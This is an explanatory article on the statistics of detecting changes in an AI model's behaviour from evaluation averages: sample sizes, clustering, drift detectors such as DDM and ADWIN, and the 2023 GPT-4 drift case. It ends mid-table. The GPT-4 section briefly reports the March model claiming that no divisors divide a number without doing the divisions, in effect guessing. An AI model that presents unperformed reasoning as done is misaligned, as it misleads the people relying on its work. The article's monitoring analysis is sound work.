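# Detecting a change in an AI model's behaviour from the average of a finite evaluation sample

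## How quickly an average of evaluation scores settles

An evaluation of an AI language model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring each response, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers, customers and outside testers average the scores into a pass rate. Many repeat the evaluation every day, week or month to find out whether the model still behaves as it did. It may not, because companies replace models with new versions, alter the software that runs them and sometimes introduce faults. But the average also moves when the model has not changed. Each round may use different questions, and a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

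Suppose a model scored 60% last month and 57% this month. If each score comes from 500 freshly drawn questions, a model that has not changed will show a gap of at least three points, in either direction, about one time in three. With 5,000 questions each month, this will happen about twice in a thousand times. To judge whether the model has changed, a tester therefore needs to estimate the size of the error from the sample size.

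### The law of large numbers

The law of large numbers is the reason to trust averages. A model's true mean score, μ, is the average over every question the testers could have drawn and every answer the model could have given. For any positive margin ε, the probability that the average of n scores misses μ by ε or more goes to zero as n grows. Bolthausen and Wüthrich (2013), in *Bernoulli's Law of Large Numbers*, state the law for scores that are uncorrelated and share one distribution with a finite mean.

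Both conditions matter for monitoring. If a company swaps the model halfway through, there is no single μ to approach, and a running mean (the average of all scores since monitoring began) mixes the old model's scores with the new one's. Some correlation between scores is allowed, because Andrei Markov showed in 1906 that the law can hold for dependent quantities. He later gave a sufficient condition, which is that the variance of the average must shrink to zero (Seneta, 2013, *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*). Strong dependence can prevent this. If every pair of scores has the same positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where σ² is the variance of one score, and no amount of data brings it below ρσ². A test made up of a thousand questions about one passage of text is close to that case, and its average settles on the model's pass rate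 for that passage rather than its overall pass rate.

The law of large numbers also describes only the limit, so it doesn't rule out an average that is still ten points from the true mean after a thousand scores.

Jacob Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who proved the first version of the law of large numbers, wanted to calculate how many observations were enough. His proof appeared in *Ars Conjectandi* in 1713, eight years after his death. As his standard for "sure enough", he took the term "moral certainty" from moral theology and gave it a probability, such as 999/1000. Hubert (2023), in *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*, notes that Bernoulli did not think one figure was right for every purpose and wanted magistrates to set it for the courts. The 95% and 80% used below are conventions of the same kind.

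Bernoulli's worked example happens to fit a model with a 60% pass rate. An urn holds r = 30 balls of one colour and s = 20 of another, t = 50 in all, and someone draws with replacement. How many draws make it more than c = 1,000 times as likely as not that the observed share lies within 1/50 of the true 3/5, that is, between 58% and 62%? In the notation that Seneta keeps from the original, the answer takes two steps:

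m = log(c(r − 1)) / log((s + 1)/s) = log 29,000 / log 1.05 ≈ 210.6, rounded up to 211

n = t × [m(1 + r/(s + 1)) − r/(s + 1)] = 50 × 511 = 25,550

The same formula with r and s exchanged gives about 24,700, so Bernoulli's answer is the larger of the two figures. That many observations are enough, but far more than necessary, since a computer search puts the smallest sufficient sample at 6,491, about a quarter of Bernoulli's. Bolthausen and Wüthrich report a suggestion by the historian Stephen Stigler that disappointment with the size of the number may have kept Bernoulli from publishing.

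### The standard error

The modern route to a sample size is shorter. The variance of a sum of n independent scores is nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true one:

standard error = σ / √n

For scores of 0 and 1 with true pass rate p, σ² equals p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 60%, σ² is 0.24 and σ is about 0.49. The standard error is then 4.9 percentage points with 100 questions, 2.4 with 400, and 1.2 with 1,600. Because the standard error is σ/√n, halving it takes four times as many questions, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

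In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic gathered these existing formulas, from error bars to sample sizes, into one framework for language model evaluations. Some evaluation software already computed standard errors, and the technical report on the Llama 3 models had given confidence intervals for a number of tests, though Miller thought some were probably too narrow and others too wide. He objected to the habit of printing the highest score in bold without asking whether the lead exceeded the noise. He proposed that every reported score carry its standard error in parentheses and the number of questions beside it.

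A standard error becomes a probability through the central limit theorem: for large n, the average follows a bell-shaped normal distribution around μ, whatever the distribution of the single scores, provided that they are independent and have finite variance. About 95% of averages then fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. So a tester who wants a margin of one point, at a pass rate near 50% where the variance peaks at 0.25, needs

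n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600 questions.

That figure rests on an approximation. A tester who wants a guarantee can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability of missing the true mean by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) for any sample size n. Setting this to 5% with ε = 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400. This is nearly double the earlier figure, and the gap widens when scores vary less, because the inequality doesn't take variance into account. At a pass rate of 95%, the normal approximation gives about 1,800 questions for the same margin, while Hoeffding's bound still gives 18,400.

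### Where the normal approximation fails

Many evaluations have only tens of questions because expert-written tasks are expensive to create and long agent tasks are expensive to run. If a model passes 18 of 20 tasks, the usual formula gives an interval from 77% to 103% for its pass rate. If it passes all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 20 tasks are too few to establish the pass rate exactly.

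Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both defects in intervals for a real 20-question benchmark of tool use. They then drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so an alarm built on them would go off for an unchanged model in 7.5% of checks instead of 5%. Much of this shortfall comes from pass rates near 0 or 1, such as those on a safety test that the model almost never fails. For a model with a pass rate around 60%, the shortfall at 100 questions is small.

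The bootstrap, which redraws many samples from the existing scores, did no better in these simulations. If all 20 scores are passes, for example, every redraw is also 20 passes, so the interval has no width. Two other methods worked: the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula for proportions, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, the lower end of both intervals is about 84%, which seems reasonable for so little evidence.

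Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary there, so he disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the theorem becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large samples, which is hard to dispute for a single pass rate.

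### The sample needed to detect a change

A margin of error describes one average. Detecting a change is harder because the tester can either raise a false alarm when the model has not changed or miss a real change. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

Start with the easy case, in which the tester knows the baseline, the score against which later ones count as changed, without error. The tester raises an alarm when the new average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the baseline, which limits false alarms to 5%. Now let the true score fall by δ. New averages scatter around a point δ below the baseline. For 80% of them to land beyond the alarm line, that point must lie a further 0.84 standard errors past the line, since a normal variable stays below its mean plus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. So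 δ has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n, and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

In practice last month's 60% is itself a sample average with its own error. The difference between two independent averages of n scores each has variance 2σ²/n, so each of the two samples must be twice as large as the formula says, and the total bill is four times as large. At a 60% pass rate, with σ² held at 0.24:

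| True change | Questions, known baseline | Questions in each of two fresh samples | Total for both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 189 | 377 | 754 |
| 5 points | 753 | 1,506 | 3,012 |
| 3 points | 2,091 | 4,182 | 8,364 |
| 1 point | 18,816 | 37,632 | 75,264 |

Detecting the drop from 60% to 57% therefore requires about 4,200 fresh questions a month. With roughly 2,050 questions in each sample, the test would miss a true three-point drop half the time. At that sample size, an observed gap of three points just reaches the alarm line, and a true drop of three points produces an observed gap below three as often as above it.

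The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable change when the sample size is fixed. With 500 questions, a tester can detect a change of 6.1 points against a known baseline, or 8.7 points between two fresh samples. With 100 questions, those thresholds rise to about 14 and 19 points. A tester who runs 100 questions a month and reports "no significant change" has therefore ruled out only a very large change.

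Published sample sizes are often smaller than those in the table, usually because the study design removes some of the variance. In Miller's example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, assuming a paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same questions, and scores free of run-to-run noise. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) planned on 300 cases for more than 85% power to detect a five-point effect. They counted how often an AI judge reversed its verdict on a case after the rules were reworded, so each case served as its own baseline.

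### Questions and repeated runs

So far σ² has been a single number. Miller splits it. Some questions are harder than others, so the model's chance of passing varies from one to the next; call the variance of those chances V(questions). And on any one question the model may pass on one run and fail on another; call the average variance of that kind V(runs). If the model answers each of n questions K times and the tester averages the K scores, then

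variance of the average = (V(questions) + V(runs)/K) / n

Adding questions shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding runs per question shrinks only the part that comes from V(runs). In Miller's illustration, the model's chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V(questions) 1/12 and V(runs) 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

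When the number of model calls is fixed and questions are plentiful, it is therefore better to add questions than to repeat them. Under Miller's assumption, running 1,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while running 100 questions ten times each gives 3.2. A tester who treats the second set as 1,000 independent scores will report 1.6 points, half the correct figure. Repeats are worthwhile when questions are scarce, or when the same questions are used every month, because the comparison between months then cancels much of the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

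How much repeating the questions reduces the variance depends on the model. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran four small open models ten times each on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong on all ten runs and 524 right on all ten, so its score did not vary between runs on nearly three quarters of the questions. Across the four models, between 74% and 96% of the variance in single scores lay between questions. Unlimited repeats would therefore remove at most about a quarter of the variance for these models, compared with two thirds in Miller's example.

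An average also can't reveal gains and losses that offset each other, however large the sample. In Cacioli's data, the average rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but by his test 321 questions reliably improved and 270 reliably worsened. Many of these changes may be noise, since randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many as 229 in each direction.

Miller advises against trying to remove V(runs) by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. In his true-or-false example, the model passes each question with some probability between 0 and 1, and at temperature zero each of those probabilities becomes 0 or 1. V(runs) falls to zero, but V(questions) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the previous total of the two. The tester therefore gains nothing over a single ordinary run and is now measuring the model at a setting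 that users may not have. Zero temperature also doesn't reliably make a model repeat itself. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent identical prompts at that setting, and the number of different texts from GPT-4o mini was about 24% of the number of runs, though a change in wording doesn't necessarily change a score.

### Related questions

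Questions often come in families: several about one passage, one problem in ten languages, many coding tasks from one repository. A model that misreads the passage tends to fail all its questions together, so each extra question from a family adds less information than a fresh one would. If questions come in clusters of m, and two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average becomes

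(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the bracketed factor the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ is zero, so clustering doesn't increase the variance of the average. It rises to m when ρ is one, and each cluster then gives only as much information as a single question. When ρ is above zero, adding questions to existing clusters soon stops making the average much more precise, and further improvement requires new clusters.

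Accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error of an average score. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for clustering and 0.44 when treating the questions as independent, a factor of three. Since standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, DROP's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

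Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew samples of 100 school mathematics problems from a benchmark that generates variants from templates. The standard deviation of the model's score across samples was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one variant of each, but 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. Error bars calculated without accounting for the templates were about equally wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much smaller for coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation within a repository was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave an average about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random.

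A sample from very few clusters gives the tester almost no data for estimating how clusters differ, so the tester cannot detect the problem from that sample alone. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to get error bars for 40 tasks from two of them, the bars contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Coverage returned to about 95% when Qiu took the within-cluster correlation, ρ, from other models' earlier results on the same benchmark and widened the ordinary error bars to match. The sample-size formula should use the same ρ. With coding tasks in groups of 20 and a ρ of 0.037, the design effect is 1.7. Detecting a three-point change between two fresh samples then takes about 7,100 tasks in each instead of 4,182, far more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

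## What a running mean does after the model changes

Suppose a model passes 60% of its tasks for some time, then drops to 55% and stays there. A tester keeps a running mean and has n₀ scores from before the drop and m from after it. On average the old scores contain 0.60n₀ passes and the new ones 0.55m, so the expected running mean is

(0.60n₀ + 0.55m) / (n₀ + m) = 0.60 − 0.05 × m/(n₀ + m)

When the model's average score drops by δ, the running mean falls by δ × m/(n₀ + m), where m/(n₀ + m) is the share of scores that come from the changed model. With 1,000 old scores and 100 new ones, that share is one eleventh and the running mean is about 59.5%. Its standard error is about 1.5 points, so this shift is indistinguishable from chance. The running mean has fallen by half of the drop after 1,000 new tasks, and by nine tenths of it only after 9,000.

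### How a long history delays the alarm

Suppose the tester knows the old 60% exactly and raises an alarm when the running mean lies 1.96 standard errors below it. The expected running mean reaches that line when

0.05 × m/(n₀ + m) = 1.96 × 0.49/√(n₀ + m)

Multiplying both sides by n₀ + m gives

0.05m = 0.96 × √(n₀ + m)

The left side is now the number of passes lost since the drop, and the right side is the largest shortfall in total passes that the tester attributes to chance. With 1,000 old scores, the two sides meet after about 820 new tasks, when the model has lost 41 passes. With 10,000 old scores, they meet after about 2,100 new tasks. If the window contains only new scores, n₀ = 0 and they meet after about 370.

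A longer history makes detection slower. It steadies the average, but it also increases the chance variation in the total number of passes, while the shortfall in passes comes only from tasks run after the change. Once n₀ is much larger than m, the right side is close to 0.96√n₀ and the delay is roughly 19√n₀ tasks, so a history a hundred times as long makes the delay about ten times as long.

At these sample sizes the tester still misses the drop about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester needs about 750 new tasks with the window. With the running mean, the tester needs about 1,320 if there are 1,000 old scores and 3,150 if there are 10,000. The delay also depends on chance variation in the old scores. The expected running mean crosses the alarm line after about 1,075 new tasks if the first 1,000 happened to average 61%, and after about 560 if they averaged 59%.

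The old scores are more useful as a baseline. A tester who has no exact figure for the old pass rate can average the old scores, average the new ones separately, and compare the two. A longer history then makes the baseline more precise and speeds detection up:

| Old scores | New tasks needed: running mean against a known 60% | New tasks needed: new average against old average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 820 | 580 |
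| 10,000 | 2,100 | 380 |
| 100,000 | 6,300 | 370 |

For the last column, we assume that the tester knows where to divide the scores. This is reasonable when a company announces a new version, but testers aren't told the date of a fault or an unannounced update.

### Slow declines and temporary faults

If the model gets worse at a steady rate from the first score onwards, its average loss so far is half its current loss, and that half is all the running mean shows. A stable history dilutes it further. When the model has lost L over the last m tasks, after n₀ stable ones, the expected running mean has fallen by

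(L/2) × m/(n₀ + m)

If a model's score declines by half a point every 100 tasks after 1,000 stable scores, the running mean is still about 58.8% when the model reaches 55%. The running mean crosses the alarm line after roughly 1,370 tasks of decline, when the model has dropped 6.8 points while the running mean has dropped only 2.0.

A temporary fault may never show up in the running mean. Suppose a fault lowers the model's pass rate from 60% to 40% for 100 tasks, after 10,000 normal ones. The average of those 100 tasks is four standard errors below 60%, which is easy to detect, but the running mean falls by only 0.2 points, less than half its standard error. Once the fault ends, even this small dip fades, because the 20 lost passes are averaged over more and more scores. A milder fault of five points, after 1,000 normal tasks, would have to last about 820 tasks before the expected running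 mean reached the alarm line.

None of this violates the law of large numbers, which assumes a single true mean. In a more general version, for independent scores whose means change, the running mean approaches the average of the true means over the whole history. A reading of 59.5% is therefore a good estimate of how the model did over all 1,100 tasks, but a poor estimate of how it is doing now. If the model stays at 55% for long enough, the running mean will approach 55% too.

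### The Drift Detection Method

Machine learning researchers met this problem with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, when the data kept changing after the classifier went into use, which they call concept drift. In *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which tracks the classifier's running error rate. DDM became one of the most cited detectors in the field and, according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), was the first with separate levels for a warning and an alarm.

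After i answers, DDM calculates the share of wrong answers so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ.

It also stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. The normal approximation behind the rule needs more than 30 answers. The two levels are

warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min

alarm: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min

Comparing the error rate with its lowest value so far makes sense for a classifier that keeps learning, because its error rate should fall while the data stay the same. A clear rise above that value therefore suggests that the data have changed. If an alarm follows a warning, a new classifier learns from the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back instead, the old classifier stays in place.

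With a long history, sᵢ is almost equal to s_min, so the standard error on the left cancels one of the three on the right. The alarm therefore goes off when the running error rate is about two standard errors above its low point, rather than three, and the warning goes off at about one.

In the running example, the error rate rises from 40% to 45%. If it was exactly 40% before the change, the expected alarm comes about 2,600 tasks after the change with 10,000 old scores, and about 6,700 tasks after it with 100,000. A short history can also delay the alarm, because it puts the alarm level further above the low. With 1,000 old scores, s_min is 1.55 points, so the alarm level is 4.6 points above the low. The running error rate can rise by at most five points, and it approaches that limit slowly, so the warning comes after about 600 tasks and the alarm after about 3,600. With fewer than about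 800 old scores, the expected error rate never reaches the alarm level.

Gradual change delays the alarm further, because the running error rate averages the slightly higher error rates from early in the decline with the much higher ones that follow. If accuracy falls by half a point per 100 tasks after 1,000 stable tasks, DDM raises its alarm about 2,100 tasks into the decline, when the model has lost more than ten points.

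The 2004 tests of DDM were easier. Gama and colleagues used eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples between changes. Seven changed abruptly, and in six of those the change reversed the correct answers. If an error rate jumps from 2% to 98% after 1,000 answers, DDM raises an alarm within ten more. On one of these datasets, detection and retraining cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. On the single gradual dataset, the error rate of the same kind of network fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, though a decision tree's fell from 20.5% to 10.9%. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data (2017)* describes slow, gradual drift as a case where DDM had failed.

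DDM also raises false alarms. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran it at its default settings on artificial streams of 20,000 examples in which nothing changed, and it raised an alarm in eight of ten runs (80%, Wilson interval 49% to 94%). Even the lower end of that interval is a high false-alarm rate. Gama and colleagues saw no alarms on a stable set of census data and took this as a sign that DDM was robust, but one dataset is weak evidence of how often false alarms happen. Much of the problem is probably that DDM checks after every answer and compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, which may have been low by chance.

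One remedy is to discard old scores. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes the Reactive Drift Detection Method, from 2017, as a remedy for DDM's loss of sensitivity over long stable periods. *Module change_detection.tornado.rddm* (Haug, 2022) documents a software version whose default settings cap a stable period at 40,000 scores and cut it back to 7,000. For a running mean compared with a known 60%, that cut would reduce the expected delay in detecting a five-point drop from about 4,000 tasks to 1,800.

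### Gaps between errors

Manuel Baena-García and colleagues offered another reply in 2006, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM). It measures the number of answers between one error and the next. When a model gets worse, its errors come closer together. EDDM keeps the average gap, p′, and the standard deviation of the gaps, s′, and compares them with the values stored when p′ + 2s′ was at its highest:

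(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

EDDM gives a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90. According to *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021), the stored maximum must come from a stable period with at least 30 errors. Collecting 30 errors takes about 75 tasks if the model fails 40% of them, but about 3,000 on a safety test that it fails 1% of the time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) calls this requirement impractical for unbalanced data, but says EDDM performs better than DDM, especially on slow change.

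In the running example, the average gap shrinks from 2.5 tasks to 2.2. EDDM's ratio would be about 0.87, low enough for an alarm, if it were calculated from the new gaps alone. But, as in DDM, p′ and s′ are averages over the whole history, so the old gaps dilute the new ones. With 1,000 old scores, the expected ratio reaches 0.90 after about 2,900 new tasks, a modest improvement on DDM. With 10,000 old scores, it takes about 29,000 new tasks, because the 0.90 threshold is fixed regardless of sample size, whereas DDM's alarm level moves closer to the low as the standard error shrinks.

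The same fixed threshold is far too tight when there is little data. In this example, the average of 30 gaps has a standard error of about 14% of the average, so it routinely falls 10% below its highest recorded value. This is consistent with Oda's results, in which EDDM raised false alarms in every run and no setting Oda tried stopped them on unchanged streams.

Khan and Sadaoui (2026) also warn in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that EDDM is sensitive to noise, yet it was one of the two most reliable of the five control-chart detectors they tested. They measured how accurately the classifier ranked examples when it was retrained after every alarm, and their artificial data contained no noise. False alarms do little harm in such a test because they only cause some unnecessary retraining, but they matter more when an engineer has to investigate each one.

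### The price of a short window

A window mean averages only the latest scores, so scores from before the change eventually drop out. In a window of 400, they dilute the effect of the change until 400 new scores have replaced them. After that, the mean measures only the changed model.

A very short window often misses small drops in the pass rate. With 100 scores, the standard error at a 60% pass rate is 4.9 points and the alarm line sits near 50%. If the model drops to 55%, only about 18% of windows will fall below that line, while an unchanged model will set off an alarm in about one window in forty. The tester can move the line, but *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that requiring a smaller change to trigger an alarm speeds up detection but causes more false alarms.

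Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, replaced the window with an average that gives each new score a weight of λ and the previous average a weight of 1 − λ, so older scores count for less and less. They compared this average with the ordinary running mean, which is useful here because it responds slowly and stays near the old level for a while after a change. They also set the alarm threshold to give a chosen average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm. Most earlier detectors didn't let users control this. If a detector reports five changes in 500 observations and its false alarms come about once every 100, all five may be false.

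The recommended λ of 0.2 suits large jumps. The variance of the weighted average settles at σ² × λ/(2 − λ), or σ²/9, the same as for a plain average of nine scores. At a 60% pass rate, the standard error is 16 points, which is too large for a five-point drop to stand out. λ would have to be about 0.005 to match the precision of a 370-score window.

The best window length also depends on how fast the model changes. Khan and Sadaoui write that small windows suit sudden changes but can miss gradual ones, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) likewise recommends small windows for fast drift and larger ones for slow drift. In the running example, if the model loses half a point every 100 tasks, the window whose expected mean crosses its alarm line soonest contains about 720 scores. If the model loses five points instead, the best window contains about 155. A tester who doesn't know how fast the model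 will change therefore can't choose the best length in advance.

### An adaptive window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removed that choice. Their detector, ADWIN, lets its window grow while the scores look stable and shortens it when they don't. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Add the newest score to the window, which now contains W scores.
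2. Cut the window into an older part of a scores and a newer part of b scores, and average each part. Do this for every possible cut.
3. For each cut, calculate the threshold ε = √(ln(4W/α) / (2h)), where 1/h = 1/a + 1/b and α is the accepted probability of a false alarm at one check.
4. If the two averages differ by more than ε at any cut, report a change and delete the oldest scores. Repeat from step 2 until no cut exceeds its threshold.

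The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In it, h measures the evidence available at a cut and is always smaller than the number of scores in the shorter part. A few recent scores therefore count as a change only if their mean is far from the mean of the older scores. With α at 5% and 10,000 older scores, the mean of the latest 100 must differ from the older mean by 26 points.

A smaller drop takes more scores to detect. In the same setting, a drop of 20 points takes about 170 new tasks and a drop of five takes about 3,900. The second figure is about ten times the 370 that a well-placed window needs, and most of the difference comes from not knowing when the change happened. If the tester had a single cut to check, ln(4/α) would replace ln(4W/α) and about 960 new tasks would be enough. ADWIN needs stronger evidence at each cut because checking every cut makes it more likely that a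 gap will appear by chance.

A long history helps ADWIN, as it should any method that uses old scores as a baseline. With 100,000 older scores, ADWIN needs about 3,300 new tasks to detect the five-point drop, half as many as DDM. With only 1,000, it isn't expected to detect the drop, because h can't exceed the number of older scores and the threshold therefore stays above seven points however many new scores arrive. To detect a drop this small, ADWIN needs more than about 3,200 older scores.

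Software versions of ADWIN run the check at intervals to save computing time. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) reports an average delay of about 23 observations for large changes when ADWIN checks every 32 observations, and most of that delay is the wait for the next check. For a five-point drop, the threshold requires thousands of scores, so this wait adds little to the delay.

In Oda's tests, ADWIN raised false alarms at an overall rate of 18%, against 65% for DDM, but it missed 60% of the changes on one type of stream. These changes were fairly small. In a related experiment on that type of stream, a classifier that never retrained scored 86.7%, while one that retrained after each alarm scored 91.7%. Each stream had 10,000 examples before the change and 10,000 after it, which by the formula is enough to detect a lasting five-point drop. But the classifier that ADWIN was monitoring kept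 learning, so its error rate probably began to recover before enough evidence had built up. Across all the streams, when ADWIN did detect a change, the delay ranged from 56 to 5,320 examples.

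## How the choice of questions decides what an average shows: GPT-4 in 2023

A detector such as ADWIN can detect that an average has changed, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on which questions the tester asked. The best-known example dates from the summer of 2023, when many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, believed it was getting worse, and OpenAI denied having degraded it. In July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of the model.

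The first version of their paper covered four tasks. They asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran as submitted and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The model gave direct answers to 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and to 5 in June. It improved, slightly, only on the 467 visual puzzles. A revised version added tasks and tested 500 composite numbers alongside the original 500, which were all prime. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

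### Four questions are enough

Sampling error can't explain a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. The usual sample-size formula gives less than one question per version because its normal approximation fails here, but Fisher's exact test still works. If each version is asked four fresh questions, the March version might get all four right and the June version all four wrong. If the versions were equally good, the four correct answers could be distributed among the eight in 70 equally likely ways, only two of which give all four to one version. The probability is 2/70, or about 3%, so the result is significant at the 5% level. With the accuracies in the paper, this result has probability 0.976⁸, or 82%, so four questions per version give slightly more than the usual 80% power.

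For the fall from 84% to 51%, the ordinary formula gives about 28 questions per version. Chen and colleagues had many more than they needed in both cases. But the first test used only primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so adding more primes from that range would not have shown how GPT-4 handled other numbers.

### When every correct answer is "prime"

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first test set contained no composite numbers. They tested the same models on 500 composites. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number. In the March transcripts, the model listed the possible divisors and stated that none of them divided the number, without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both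 versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

The effect on the average is easy to calculate. Let a model answer "prime" with probability g, whether or not the number is prime, and let s be the share of primes in the test. Its expected accuracy is

sg + (1 − s)(1 − g)

When g moves from g₁ to g₂, accuracy changes by (2s − 1)(g₂ − g₁). For a model that goes from answering "prime" 95% of the time to 5%:

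| Share of primes in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5% | −90 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 27.5% | −45 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 11% | 15% | 85% | +70 |
| 0% | 5% | 95% | +90 |

About one in nine whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so a tester who picked numbers at random from that range would have got the result in the 11% row and reported a large improvement.

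On the balanced set, average accuracy stays at 50% even though about nine answers in ten have changed, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy would miss the change. The change shows up in the share of "prime" answers, which falls by 90 points on every mix of questions. In both months, the model answered "prime" at the same rate for primes as for composites, which shows that it couldn't tell them apart.

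### Behaviour and ability

GPT-4 scored 84% on the revised paper's balanced set in March, but its score should have stayed near 50% if it had only swapped one guess for another. The likely reason is that the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes together and threw out any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The revised paper drew its composites uniformly from the whole range, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that answers "composite" to these numbers and "prime" to all others would get every prime right and 67% of the composites, for an average of 84%. This matches the March score, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way. The June score of 51% is about what a model would get by always answering "composite".

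So the March version probably recognised some easy composites, and with the same prompt the June version mostly didn't. The June version may still have had the ability, though. Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability" for what a model can do and "behaviour" for what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often, but companies regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, a cheaper second stage of training. Behaviour is therefore likely to change more than capability over three months.

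The revised paper contains evidence for this reading. One added task was to count "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. When Chen and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 35% between the two versions, but it rose from 27% to 32% without that request. On the prime questions too, the June version often ignored the request for steps and answered only yes or no. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability.

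The programming result depended on the scoring rule. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. If the two results are treated as independent samples of 50 problems, the 42-point fall under the original scoring is about five standard errors, while the corrected 18-point rise is only about 1.9. The data are therefore strong evidence that the format changed, but weaker evidence that the code improved. The format change would still have broken any company's software that ran GPT-4's output directly.

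GPT-4 may still have lost some ability. But a low score with one prompt is weak evidence of that, and a tester should also try other prompts and a more lenient scoring rule before claiming a loss.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Accuracy often changes much less than the answers do, and the guessing model in the table is an extreme case. If a share a of questions goes from wrong to right between two versions and a share b goes from right to wrong, accuracy changes by a − b, while the share that switched, often called churn, is a + b. In the revised 2023 paper, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a medical exam fell by 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of those changes were due to chance, since running one version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey changed between 3% and 7% of its answers.

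Cacioli's study used repeated runs to separate churn from chance. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (both with 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 (7 and 8 billion), using equal numbers of questions from physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether an individual patient has improved. For each question, he divided the change in pass rate by the standard error of the difference and counted the change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below -1.96.

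| Versions compared | Accuracy | Reliably improved | Reliably worsened | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 21.3% |
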